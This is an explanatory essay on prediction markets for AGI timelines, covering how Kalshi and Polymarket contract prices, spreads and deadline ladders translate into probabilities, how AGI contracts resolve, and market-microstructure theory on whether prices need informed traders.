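# Prediction markets on transformative-AI timelines and why they need participants who know the outcome

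## What are prediction markets on AI dates, and what do they say now?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. Most of the familiar examples are about elections and sport, but exchanges now also list contracts on artificial intelligence, such as when a company will release its next model, which firm will have the best model at the end of a month, and by what year someone will have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Prices move as people buy and sell, and readers commonly take a contract's price as the probability of the event.

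Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, with some forecasters naming 2027 and others 2050, and those who are wrong usually lose little. A prediction market could do better because every trader has a stake in the answer, and anyone who knows more than the crowd can profit by correcting the price. But a market can only combine what its traders know, and it is unclear whether anyone knows much about an event without precedent. How much this matters depends partly on what an AGI contract covers, which is often narrower than its name suggests.

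### From price to probability

An event contract has two sides, Yes and No. Whoever holds Yes collects one dollar if the event happens by the deadline; otherwise, whoever holds No collects it.

Suppose a Yes share costs 14 cents and a trader gives the event a 20% chance. The share is worth 20 cents to her on average, so she expects a profit of 6 cents on each one she buys. In general, the expected profit per share is q − p, where q is the probability she gives the event and p is the price in dollars. She has reason to keep buying until she runs out of money, becomes unwilling to risk more, or sees the price reach 20 cents, where the expected profit is zero. A trader who gives the event a 10% chance has reason to buy No. The price settles somewhere between the two beliefs, which is why people read cents as per cent. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) explains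 a Yes price of 14 cents to customers as a 14% chance, and CBS Sports' *Super Bowl odds 2027, NFL predictions* (2026) equates a 16-cent price on the San Francisco 49ers with a 16% probability.

A market's price gives only an approximate probability, because trading costs money, people dislike risk, and a dollar in 2030 is worth less than a dollar today. That probability also reflects only the opinions of the people who traded, weighted by how much money each of them put in.

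Among the sites that publish odds on AGI, Kalshi and Polymarket take real money. Kalshi is an American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket settles trades in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, and directs people in the United States to a separate site. Manifold users trade play money, so a bad forecast lowers only their standing on the site. Metaculus is a forecasting poll rather than a market. Its users submit probabilities or dates, and the site combines them.

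### The order book and the money behind a price

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The bid is the highest price anyone will currently pay, the ask is the lowest price at which anyone will sell, and the spread is the gap between them. Traders can accept the best price on the list to trade immediately, or add their own offer and wait for someone to accept it.

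An exchange for event contracts can also match two buyers. If one person offers 15 cents for Yes and another offers 85 cents for No, the exchange can take the combined dollar, issue one share of each kind and hold the money until the outcome is known. The exchange then takes no risk on the event.

A market on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how Polymarket calculates the percentage it displays. On 4 November 2026, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed Yes at 68.3 cents and No at 37.3 cents for a stock-market debut at between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. A Yes share and a No share together pay out $1, so an offer to sell No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to a bid of 62.7 cents for Yes. The displayed 65.5% was the midpoint between that bid, the best for Yes, and the best ask of 68.3 cents. Anyone who bought Yes and immediately sold it would have lost 5.6 cents a share.

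Spreads are a bigger problem at low prices. For a valuation between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion, the same arithmetic gives a bid of 3.2 cents and an ask of 11.1 cents. Polymarket displayed 7%, but nobody could have bought or sold immediately at 7 cents, and a trader who put the probability anywhere between about 3% and 11% had no reason to accept either price. Contracts on AGI within a year or so trade at similarly low prices. Octagon AI, a site that analyses Kalshi's markets, lists Yes and No prices for the OpenAI contract that also add up to more than a dollar.

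Many of the standing offers come from market makers, people or programs that always offer both to buy and to sell, hoping to earn the spread between the two prices. Some do this under an agreement with the exchange. In a 2024 filing with the CFTC, Kalshi referred to its market makers' "quoting obligations" and defended a rule that lets them hold larger positions before the exchange starts to scrutinise them. Kalshi argued that quoting would otherwise push them past the lower levels.

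Volume is the total value of all past trades. Open interest is the number of contracts outstanding at a given moment, each a pair of Yes and No shares for which the exchange still holds a dollar. The two can differ widely. If Ann buys Yes at 15 cents while Ben buys No at 85, the exchange creates one pair, volume rises, and open interest goes from zero to one. If Ann later sells her share to Carla, volume rises again and open interest stays at one. If Carla and Ben then both want to sell, the exchange can retire the pair and split the dollar between them, which raises volume a third time and returns open interest to zero.

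An exit of this sort occurred in Polymarket's earlier contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading data, lists one trader selling 1,750 Yes shares at 0.1 cents while another sold 1,750 No shares at 99.9 cents. The first received $1.75 and the second about $1,750. Those prices left hardly any uncertainty about the event, so part of a large volume figure may come from people closing their positions after the outcome was nearly certain.

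### The contracts on AGI

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Effects of that size could take years to show up in statistics, which would make a contract on them awkward to settle. The main contracts on AI dates use the term AGI, which refers to what a system can do. A system might match people at most intellectual work for years before firms reorganised themselves around it, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive is not a forecast of when AI will be transformative.

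People also disagree about what AGI means. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outdo the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. Lee (2026) compares the two in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an essay whose Korean title asks whether that forecast can be scored. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived, and Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) responded that no one can agree on what the term means.

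The best-known AGI contracts avoid the difficulty by paying out on an announcement. Under the rules on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the Kalshi contract of the same name pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the source for checking the outcome. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet through which people can trade the contract, showed Yes prices in April 2026 of 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030.

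Kalshi has a companion contract, "When will any company achieve AGI?". If both contracts use the same test, this one should never cost less than the OpenAI contract with the same deadline, since an announcement by OpenAI would trigger both. The difference between their prices would then measure the chance that another company announces AGI by that deadline and OpenAI does not.

Polymarket's contract "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?" has a slightly looser rule. It pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created an artificial general intelligence. Official information from OpenAI is the primary source, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. The contract opened on 28 October 2025. Yes shares cost 14 cents when total trading had reached $68,600, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before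 2027?* put Yes at 12% in early June 2026.

Trading in the contract has been light, totalling about $78,000 by 11 June 2026. Struct counted 504 traders and 3,371 transactions, or roughly $155 per trader and $23 per transaction. The site put the contract's liquidity, the money in offers waiting on the book, at $9,139, so one person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price a long way. Polymarket nonetheless said the contract had "a deep pool of market participants".

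Contracts on release dates attract far more trading. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Value the Markets' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* reported $342,392 of trading within 24 hours in Polymarket's contracts on its release date. That is more than four times what the AGI contract had drawn in seven and a half months, and about a thousand times its daily average. Traders evidently had some information about the release, since the contract for release by 23 April had jumped from 61% to 86% the day before. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported nearly $10 million in bets on a single OpenAI model. The same column put the real-money odds on AGI at between 11% and 15%, while Manifold's play-money traders put the date near 2036.

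Interest in the announcement question may even have fallen. The 2025 contract, which had the same rule, ended with $358,000 of trading and 1,000 traders. The comparison somewhat favors the 2025 contract, because its total includes the closing trades at 99.9 cents, while the current contract's total stops in June, with more than six months left to run. All the prices above also predate September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and a public dispute began over whether AGI had arrived.

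### Reading a deadline ladder

Kalshi's three April prices are for contracts on the same event with different deadlines, a set called a deadline ladder. Together, the prices give a rough forecast of when the event will happen, while a single price gives only the chance that it happens before one deadline.

The prices must rise with the deadline, because an announcement before 2027 is also an announcement before 2028. If Yes were cheaper for the later deadline, a trader could make a guaranteed profit. Suppose Yes on "before 2027" traded at 30 cents, so that No cost 70, while Yes on "before 2028" cost 26. A trader could buy the 2027 No and the 2028 Yes for 96 cents together. At least one would pay a dollar whatever happened, and both would pay if the announcement came during 2027.

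The same pair of trades can be used to find the implied probability for a single year. At the actual April prices, ignoring the spread, No on "before 2027" cost about 85 cents and Yes on "before 2028" cost 26, for a total of $1.11. The pair paid $2 if the announcement came in 2027 and $1 otherwise. The extra 11 cents therefore bought a $1 bet on 2027, so the ladder implied an 11% chance of an announcement that year.

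That 11% is the chance as seen from April 2026. To compare one year with another, it helps to ask a conditional question: if OpenAI has announced nothing by the start of a year, how likely is an announcement during it? For 2027 the answer is

(0.26 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.11 / 0.85 ≈ 12.9%.

The next rung covers two years, 2028 and 2029. If there is no announcement before 2028, the chance of one in those two years is (0.44 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 24.3%. If the yearly chance h is the same in both years, then (1 − h)² = 0.56 / 0.74, which gives h ≈ 13.0%.

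| Deadline | Yes price, April 2026 | Added since the previous deadline | Chance per year, if nothing earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 15 points | about 20% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 11 points | 12.9% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 18 points over two years | 13.0% |

From 2027 onwards the yearly chance is almost constant, as one would expect if traders thought an announcement about as likely in one year as in the next. Traders with strong but opposing views could also produce this pattern, so it does not prove that they know nothing. But a trader with good reason to expect the announcement in 2028, for example, and enough money to act on it, would have made the chance for that year stand out.

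The first contract, which covers the period to the end of 2026, does not fit the rate of 13% a year. It had about eight and a half months left in mid-April, so 15% corresponds to a yearly rate of around 20%. At 13% a year, it should have cost a little over 9 cents. Traders may have thought the event was unusually likely in 2026, or the price may have been too high, as prices of unlikely events in small markets can be.

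The ladder does not give a median date either. Its last contract, for the end of 2029, is at 44%. The other 56% covers every later date and the possibility that OpenAI never makes such an announcement. If the rate of 13% a year continued, the total would reach 50% in the autumn of 2030, but traders did not price that date. It depends on an assumption about the years after the last contract.

Differences between prices are much less reliable than the prices themselves. Suppose each of the first two displayed prices could be off by 3 cents in either direction, about half the spread in the Anthropic market. The conditional chance for 2027 would be 6% if the true values were 18% and 23%, but 19% if they were 12% and 29%. The near-equality of 12.9% and 13.0% is therefore partly luck, and only the broad pattern of prices across dates deserves much trust.

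The ladder also helps with interpreting changes in a price over time. A contract with a deadline loses value as the deadline approaches, even if nobody changes their mind. At a steady rate, 15% in mid-April falls to about 12.4% in early June because less of the year is left. Polymarket's price in early June was very close to this, at 12%. The two exchanges have slightly different rules, so the match may be a coincidence, but the lower price in June is not evidence that traders had become more sceptical.

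### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Resolution is the decision about whether an event happened under a contract's written rules. Even simple events need careful wording. Polymarket's contract on the release date of Astra counted only a model that the general public could use, and excluded labelling errors and placeholder text on OpenAI's website. For AGI, the choice of rule largely determines which event the price forecasts.

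A contract that depends on an announcement has the advantage that almost anyone can check the outcome. What it measures, however, is a company's conduct as well as its technology. In symbols,

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement | no AGI),

where the vertical bar means "given". Kalshi's 44% for an announcement before 2030 could come from traders who think AGI 60% likely by then, expect OpenAI to announce it in 70% of those cases, and see a 5% chance of a false claim otherwise. It could equally come from traders who think AGI only 30% likely, an announcement near certain (90%) if it comes, and a premature claim quite likely (24%) if it does not. Nothing in the price tells these apart.

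The company's incentives therefore directly affect the market's price. For years, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would also have had legal consequences, because its contract with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to that event. *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (Miller, April 2026) reported that the companies' AGI agreement had ended. Such a change can make an announcement more or less likely even if the models' capabilities stay the same.

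When a contract depends on a benchmark, a standard test with a numerical score, the company doesn't decide the outcome. One Polymarket contract, which the tracking site Orrery showed at 24 cents in August 2026, depended on the next Astra model's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Under its rules, the score had to come from a single named results page, so a model that nobody added to that page could not trigger a payout, however well it did elsewhere. A 2025 contract, whose rules Struct reproduces, combined several benchmarks. It paid Yes only if none of a list of things happened, including a score of at least 90% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and at least 85% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

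A contract with an exact score threshold can still be ambiguous, because a test score depends on how the tester runs the test. For example, the score can change with the harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and manages its memory. Suppose a model scored 70% on ARC-AGI-2 with one harness and 90% with another. A contract that resolved Yes at 85% or more would resolve No on the first result and Yes on the second. If the contract didn't specify the harness, traders would be betting on which one somebody later chose. Even the 90% score would not settle whether the model was AGI, since a set of puzzles covers only a small part of intellectual work.

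After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people disagreed widely about what counts as AGI. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived and credited Astra. His post drew both supporters and detractors (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). TechSpot noted that this was his second such declaration of the year and thought he sounded as if he was trying to sell chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

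Huang's statement doesn't count for Kalshi's and Polymarket's OpenAI contracts because he does not speak for OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a harder case. TechSpot reports that he also thinks AGI is already here. He is surely an official representative of the company, but believing or saying that AGI exists is not the same as announcing that OpenAI has created it. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, a small Manifold market that resolved No in August 2025, used a different standard. Its rules counted statements from key executives as evidence, but only if they were made when the model was released.

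Someone has to rule on such cases, so traders may end up betting on the ruling rather than on the announcement itself. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which an approved proposer submits an outcome with a deposit. The outcome stands unless someone challenges it in time, and if a dispute goes far enough, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it. ClearMarket notes that the rules of the AGI contract list more than one kind of source but include no way to settle a conflict between them. If OpenAI's statements and the press consensus conflicted, the voters would have to choose.

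A contract could also appoint a judge from the start to apply a definition such as LEAP's. The price would then be closer to a forecast of what people want to know, but the judge would need evidence on most kinds of office and professional work, and a good deal of discretion in weighing it. Benaich, who grades his own forecasts each year, marked two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. A contract that pays a dollar or nothing doesn't allow for "partly right", so the judge would have to rule a mixed case yes or no, and traders would have to guess which. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists whether scaling, the building of ever larger models, will lead all the way to AGI among several important questions, and notes that some of them are too distant, too conditional or too hard to resolve for today's markets. The exchanges have mostly listed questions they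 can settle easily, which for AGI has meant questions about what OpenAI says about itself.

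## Why does a price need traders who know more than others?

Kalshi's AGI prices imply a steady yearly chance of AGI, which a market could produce even if no trader knew anything about when AGI would arrive. Whether these prices deserve attention depends on how much a trader must know before her trades improve them.

A price is informative if it adds something to what a reader can learn about the event from the published facts. The weak claim is that this requires at least one trader with private information, meaning knowledge that bears on the outcome and is not yet in the price. That knowledge may be partial, and it may come from better analysis of public facts or from access to secret ones. The strong claim is that at least one trader must know the outcome.

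The difference between the claims is large for AGI, because perhaps nobody can know today whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030, but many people could know something that shifts the odds. If the strong claim were true, other people would learn nothing useful from their trades. The remaining sections test both claims, starting with economic theory in this one.

### Why private information alone produces no trade

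Private information can discourage trade as well as motivate it, because a careful seller will wonder why a buyer is so keen.

The theory starts with *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which considers two people with the same prior, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. They then see different evidence and revise their probabilities for some event. Aumann proved that if the revised probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

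He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose Ann and Ben start by thinking every bias equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. Ann sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Now suppose Ann and Ben each saw four tosses, three of them heads for Ann and three of them tails for Ben, and neither knows how many the other saw. Their figures are again 2/3 and 1/3, but Ann can't tell whether Ben's 1/3 rests on one toss or several, so they may still disagree after exchanging figures once. If they keep announcing revised figures, they will end up with the same one. A market price has a similar limitation, since it reflects opinion without showing the evidence behind it.

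The proof starts with all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. Ann's private evidence divides them into groups, and her probability must be the same in every group, or Ben could not be sure of it. Her probability across all the groups is therefore the same number. The same reasoning applies to Ben, and because they share a prior, their probabilities across all the situations must match.

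A bet that two people both accept is a kind of public disagreement. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) uses Aumann's definition of common knowledge to prove the no-trade theorem, which shows when such bets cannot happen. In the model, people have already made every trade that suits their tastes, wealth and exposure to risk, and some of them then receive private information. If everyone dislikes risk and would interpret the information in the same way, and it is common knowledge that all sides are willing to trade, no trade takes place.

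Their example shows how a bet unravels. Suppose Ann will win a dollar from Ben if an event happens and pay him a dollar if it does not. There are five possible clues, and both people know these probabilities:

| Clue | Clue appears and event happens | Clue appears and event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann cannot tell clue 1 from clue 2, or 3 from 4. Ben cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the clue is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, which gives the event a 2/3 chance, so she wants to bet on it. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, which gives the event a 1/3 chance, so he wants to bet against it.

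But each should consider when the other would refuse. Ben would refuse at clue 1, where the event is 80% likely. So if Ann knows the clue is 1 or 2 and Ben accepts, the clue must be 2, where the event is only 25% likely, and she should refuse. Similarly, Ann would refuse at clue 5. So if Ben knows the clue is 4 or 5 and Ann accepts, the clue must be 4, where the event is 75% likely, and he should refuse.

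At clue 3, Ann can now reason that Ben would have turned her down if the clue were 4. His acceptance therefore means the clue is 3, so the chance is exactly one half. The bet then has an expected value of zero for both of them, and either will refuse it if they dislike risk even slightly.

Milgrom and Stokey found the implications disturbing. If traders can't profit from information, it is unclear why they would gather it or how it would get into prices. *Archive for the 'Paul Milgrom' Category*, on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that people obviously do profit from private information, and argues that the result should have counted against the theory's assumption about how traders form expectations.

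People do trade in real markets, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail there. Some people may trade for reasons other than information, disagree about what the evidence means, or not think hard about why the other side is willing to trade. The meaning of a price depends on which of these is happening.

### Who pays for the research

Information also takes money or effort to acquire. If a price already revealed everything that anyone had learned, a trader who did research would do no better than one who only looked at the price, so nobody would do any. But if nobody did research, the price would reveal nothing, and the first person to do some would profit, so neither situation can last. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) sets out this paradox.

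Their solution depends on noise, meaning price movements unrelated to information. In their model, traders can pay to learn part of an asset's return, but nobody can learn the rest. The supply of the asset also varies at random. When the price is high, traders who have done no research can't tell whether others have good news or supply happens to be low. The price therefore reveals only some of the news, and those who paid for it earn something in return. More people pay until the advantage just covers the cost.

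At that point, in their example,

1 − R² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

R² measures how closely the price follows the learnable part of the return, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The research costs c, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. The quality of the research, n, is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unlearnable part.

Suppose a times c is 0.1, which makes the numerator about 0.22. If research can remove half of the uncertainty about the return, n is 1 and R² is 0.78. If it can remove only a fifth, n is 0.25 and R² falls to 0.11. If it can remove less than about 18%, nobody pays for research and the price reveals none of it. The price in a market on AGI dates could be uninformative even though research would turn up something, because the findings would not be worth the cost.

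The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because two effects cancel exactly in this model. More noise hides informed traders better, but this also makes research more profitable, so more people do it.

If research revealed the return exactly, informed traders would respond so strongly that others could learn the return from the price, and the paradox would return in full. As research gets close to perfect accuracy, the share of traders who pay for it falls towards zero, and so does the amount of trade. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that markets are thin both when almost everyone is informed and when almost nobody is, because in either case traders have nearly the same beliefs.

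### How a market maker learns from orders

Traders in the Grossman–Stiglitz model ignore the effect of their own trades on the price. A real insider, an informed trader whose job or position gives access to non-public facts, would take that effect into account. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), someone who sees a better-informed person selling must decide how to respond, and the seller must decide how to trade knowing that response.

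*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with one insider, competing market makers and a group of noise traders, who trade for reasons other than information, such as entertainment or a need for cash. The market makers see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell which came from the insider.

For example, suppose an asset trades for a single round. Its value averages $50, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' net order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The market maker's best response is to raise the price by half a cent for every share of net buying. An insider who knows that the asset is worth $60 expects a profit of x(60 − 50 − 0.005x) dollars from buying x shares. That profit is largest at 1,000 shares, which brings the price to $55 on average, halfway from the starting price to the true value.

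If there is twice as much noise trading, the market maker adjusts the price by only a quarter of a cent per share. The insider buys 2,000 shares, again at an average price of $55. His expected profit doubles from $5,000 to $10,000, and the noise traders pay for it. If there are many rounds of trading, he spreads out his purchases to hide them among the noise trades, and the price reflects everything he knows by the time trading ends.

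*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a market where customers arrive one at a time, and each can buy one share, sell one share or leave. The market maker quotes her prices before she knows what the next customer will do. She faces adverse selection, since anyone who knows more than she does will trade only when her price is wrong. The older intuition, which *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes, is that she can stay in business only if she earns more from other customers than she loses to informed ones. Glosten and Milgrom worked out the prices that would let her break even.

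Their model suits an event contract. Suppose everyone starts with a 30% probability for the event. A share m of the customers know the outcome, so they buy Yes if the event will happen and sell Yes if it won't. The rest are noise traders, who buy or sell with equal probability. The next customer buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2 if the event will happen, and with probability (1 − m)/2 if it won't.

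The market maker sets her ask at the probability she would give the event after seeing a purchase, and her bid at the probability she would give it after seeing a sale. She then has no reason to regret either trade. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence,

ask = 0.30(1 + m) / [0.30(1 + m) + 0.70(1 − m)]

bid = 0.30(1 − m) / [0.30(1 − m) + 0.70(1 + m)].

After each trade she repeats the calculation from her new probability. The last column below shows the average number of trades needed for the price to reach 95 cents when the event is going to happen.

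| Share who know the outcome | Bid | Ask | Average trades to reach 95 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0¢ | 30.0¢ | never |
| 0.1 | 26.0¢ | 34.4¢ | 190 |
| 0.2 | 22.2¢ | 39.1¢ | 50 |
| 0.5 | 12.5¢ | 56.3¢ | 8 |
| 1 | 0¢ | 100¢ | no trade |

If nobody knows the outcome, the price stays at 30 cents no matter how people trade. Even a thousand purchases in a row would give the market maker no reason to change it, because she knows her customers choose at random.

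If every customer knows the outcome, the market maker has to bid 0 cents and ask 100 cents to avoid losing money. Nobody can gain by trading at those prices, so trade stops, and an observer can't learn anything about the outcome from the quotes.

Prices therefore need both informed traders and noise traders. When a tenth of customers know the outcome, a noise trader pays 34.4 cents to buy a share worth 30 cents on average, or receives 26 cents for selling one. These losses of about 4 cents a share pay for the informed traders' profits. Having more informed traders makes the price accurate sooner but costs noise traders more on each trade. Glosten and Milgrom found that doubling a small proportion of informed traders roughly doubles the spread and cuts the number of trades needed for an accurate price to about a quarter.

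The noise traders in the table trade at any price, but Glosten and Milgrom also considered noise traders who refuse some prices. Suppose, for the same contract, that their valuations of a Yes share are spread evenly from 0 to 60 cents, and that they buy only if their valuation is above the ask and sell only if it is below the bid. Once more than about 19% of customers know the outcome, no ask below a dollar lets the market maker break even. A higher ask reduces her losses to informed traders, but it also drives away the noise traders whose purchases would have covered those losses. Above about 42%, her bid also falls to zero and the market closes. It stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way.

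Noise traders can also push prices away from the right value. Brown and Yang (2018), in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, set out the arguments on both sides and found that tennis betting prices became less accurate when football tournaments drew bettors away.

The formulas can also be used in reverse, to calculate the share of informed traders that would explain a given spread. In Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation at its stock-market debut, the most likely range is quoted at 62.7 and 68.3 cents, which would fit a market where 6% of traders know the outcome. An unlikely range is quoted at 3.2 and 11.1 cents, which would fit a share of 32%. Both ranges concern the same debut and probably attract similar traders, so adverse selection is unlikely to explain all of the wider spread.

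Market makers also widen their spreads to cover their costs. Glosten and Milgrom showed that spreads set for this reason tend to make prices bounce back after each trade, while spreads due to adverse selection alone do not. Someone with a full record of trades in an AGI contract could use this difference to estimate whether its market makers are worried about insiders.

In the model, the market maker also has unlimited money and knows how many of her customers are informed. If she believed that a tenth of them knew the outcome when none did, random orders would move her price. After 100 trades, the price would be below 6 cents or above 76 cents more than a third of the time. A large price movement is therefore weak evidence that anyone has learned something, especially in a market as small as Polymarket's AGI contract.

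### How little a trader needs to know

Kyle's insider and the informed customers in the table know exactly what the asset is worth, but the models don't need this assumption, so they don't support the strong claim. Glosten and Milgrom's general model allows information of any quality, and they add that their "insiders" may simply be people who are good at interpreting public information. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) applies Kyle's model to real markets and likewise counts superior analysis as a possible source of a trader's edge.

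Suppose nobody knows the outcome. Half the customers are noise traders. Each of the others has a private signal that is right 60% of the time, whether or not the event is going to happen. Given the outcome, the signals are independent, so one trader's mistake does not make another's more likely. A trader who starts at a probability of 30% moves to 39% after a favourable signal and to 22% after an unfavourable one.

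If the event will happen, the next customer buys with probability

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55.

When a tenth of the customers knew the outcome, the probability was

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

If the event won't happen, the probability is 0.45 in both markets. Orders are equally informative in both, so the market maker sets the same bid of 26.0 cents and ask of 34.4 cents. The traders with signals are willing to trade at these prices, since 39% is above the ask and 22% is below the bid.

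Anyone with a fresh signal has a reason to trade on it, whatever the current price. A favourable signal multiplies a trader's odds by 1.5, while a purchase multiplies the market maker's odds by only 1.22, because it may have come from a noise trader. If the event is going to happen, the price again takes 190 trades on average to reach 95 cents, and with enough trades it gets as close to a dollar as one likes.

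The strong claim fails in this model because the price approaches the truth even though no trader's own signal could have raised her estimate from the starting 30% to more than 39%. In general, if a share s of customers have independent signals that are right with probability r, the quotes are the same as if a share s(2r − 1) knew the outcome. The weak claim still holds, because when r is one half, the signals are no better than a coin toss, s(2r − 1) is zero, and the price stays at 30 cents.

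But traders in the two markets earn very different amounts. Someone who knows that the event will happen makes 65.6 cents on each share she buys for 34.4 cents. Someone with a favourable 60% signal expects to make only 4.8 cents. If getting the signal cost her more than that per share she could trade, she wouldn't bother, and the price wouldn't reflect her information. Partial knowledge is enough to make a price accurate, but traders may not earn enough from it to justify acquiring it.

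The probability of an AGI announcement may also change while people are trading, as companies make progress or change their plans. Das's *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model* extends the model to informed traders with noisy signals about a value that changes over time. The market maker keeps updating her estimate of that value from the orders.

The result depends heavily on the signals being independent. Suppose the same half of the customers share one signal, perhaps because they have all read the same chart of benchmark scores. The first quotes don't change, since each of these customers is still right 60% of the time. But a second purchase is weaker evidence than the first, because it may come from another reader of the same chart. The market maker can learn only whether the chart favors yes or no. Even if she read it herself, her probability would rise no higher than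 39% or fall no lower than 22%.

| Purchases minus sales | Price with independent signals | Price with one shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0¢ | 30.0¢ |
| 1 | 34.4¢ | 34.4¢ |
| 2 | 39.0¢ | 37.2¢ |
| 4 | 48.9¢ | 38.9¢ |
| 10 | 76.1¢ | 39.1¢ |
| 20 | 96.0¢ | 39.1¢ |

When the informed traders all share one signal, the price soon gets close to 39 cents, and further purchases add no information. A thousand of these traders contribute no more than one would if the market maker could see her signal directly. The signal is wrong 40% of the time, and trading then moves the price in the wrong direction and leaves it there.

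Most real cases lie in between, because traders' evidence partly overlaps. In *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2014) showed that a one-round version of Kyle's model has exactly one solution of the linear kind he used for almost any pattern of overlap. For AGI contracts, overlap is probably a bigger concern than the lack of anyone who knows the date. If most traders rely on the same test results and statements by company executives, the number of traders is a poor guide to how much evidence the price reflects.

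### Trading on opinions

The main objection to this account is that people don't need private information to trade. Two people with different priors can study the same evidence, tell each other everything they know and still disagree. Both will then be happy to bet, so disagreement alone could keep a market busy.

Aumann was unsure about assuming a common prior. He took the assumption from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people's probabilities should differ only if their information differs. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions keep disagreeing. He thought this evidence was inconclusive, since each person might suspect the other of some systematic bias.

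*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies further unstated assumptions in his proof, including common knowledge of how each person revises her beliefs. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* questions the assumption of a common prior for people who have to learn about the world from experience. This doubt is especially serious for AGI, because people have no earlier arrivals of AGI to learn from.

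The Glosten–Milgrom model may already include such traders as noise traders. Its noise traders differ in how much they value a share, and Glosten and Milgrom note that this could reflect different subjective views of what it will pay. So a trader whom the market maker counts as noise may consider herself well informed.

But a price formed this way averages opinions, weighted by money. Suppose people with 80% of the money in a market give an event a 5% chance, and those with the other 20% give it a 60% chance. The money-weighted average is 16%. If people bet cautiously, staking more the further the price is from their own view, the price can equal this average. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, 2006) shows this for a standard model of attitudes to risk.

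If they all bet everything they have, the price is 20 cents instead. With $1,000 in the market, the optimists spend $200 on Yes and the pessimists spend $800 on No. The two sides must hold equal numbers of shares, and at 20 cents each side gets 1,000. Charles Manski, in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), used this kind of betting to show how far a price can be from the average belief. A price of 14 cents, as in Polymarket's AGI contract, would mean only that people with 14% of the money thought the event more than 14% likely. The money-weighted average belief could be anywhere between about 2% and 26%.

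In either case the price can change without anyone having learned anything. If the optimists in the example came to hold 40% of the money, the price would rise to 27 cents with cautious betting and to 40 cents with all-in betting. A rich newcomer with strong views would have the same effect. The price would still reflect what people with money in the market think, but it would add no evidence about the event.

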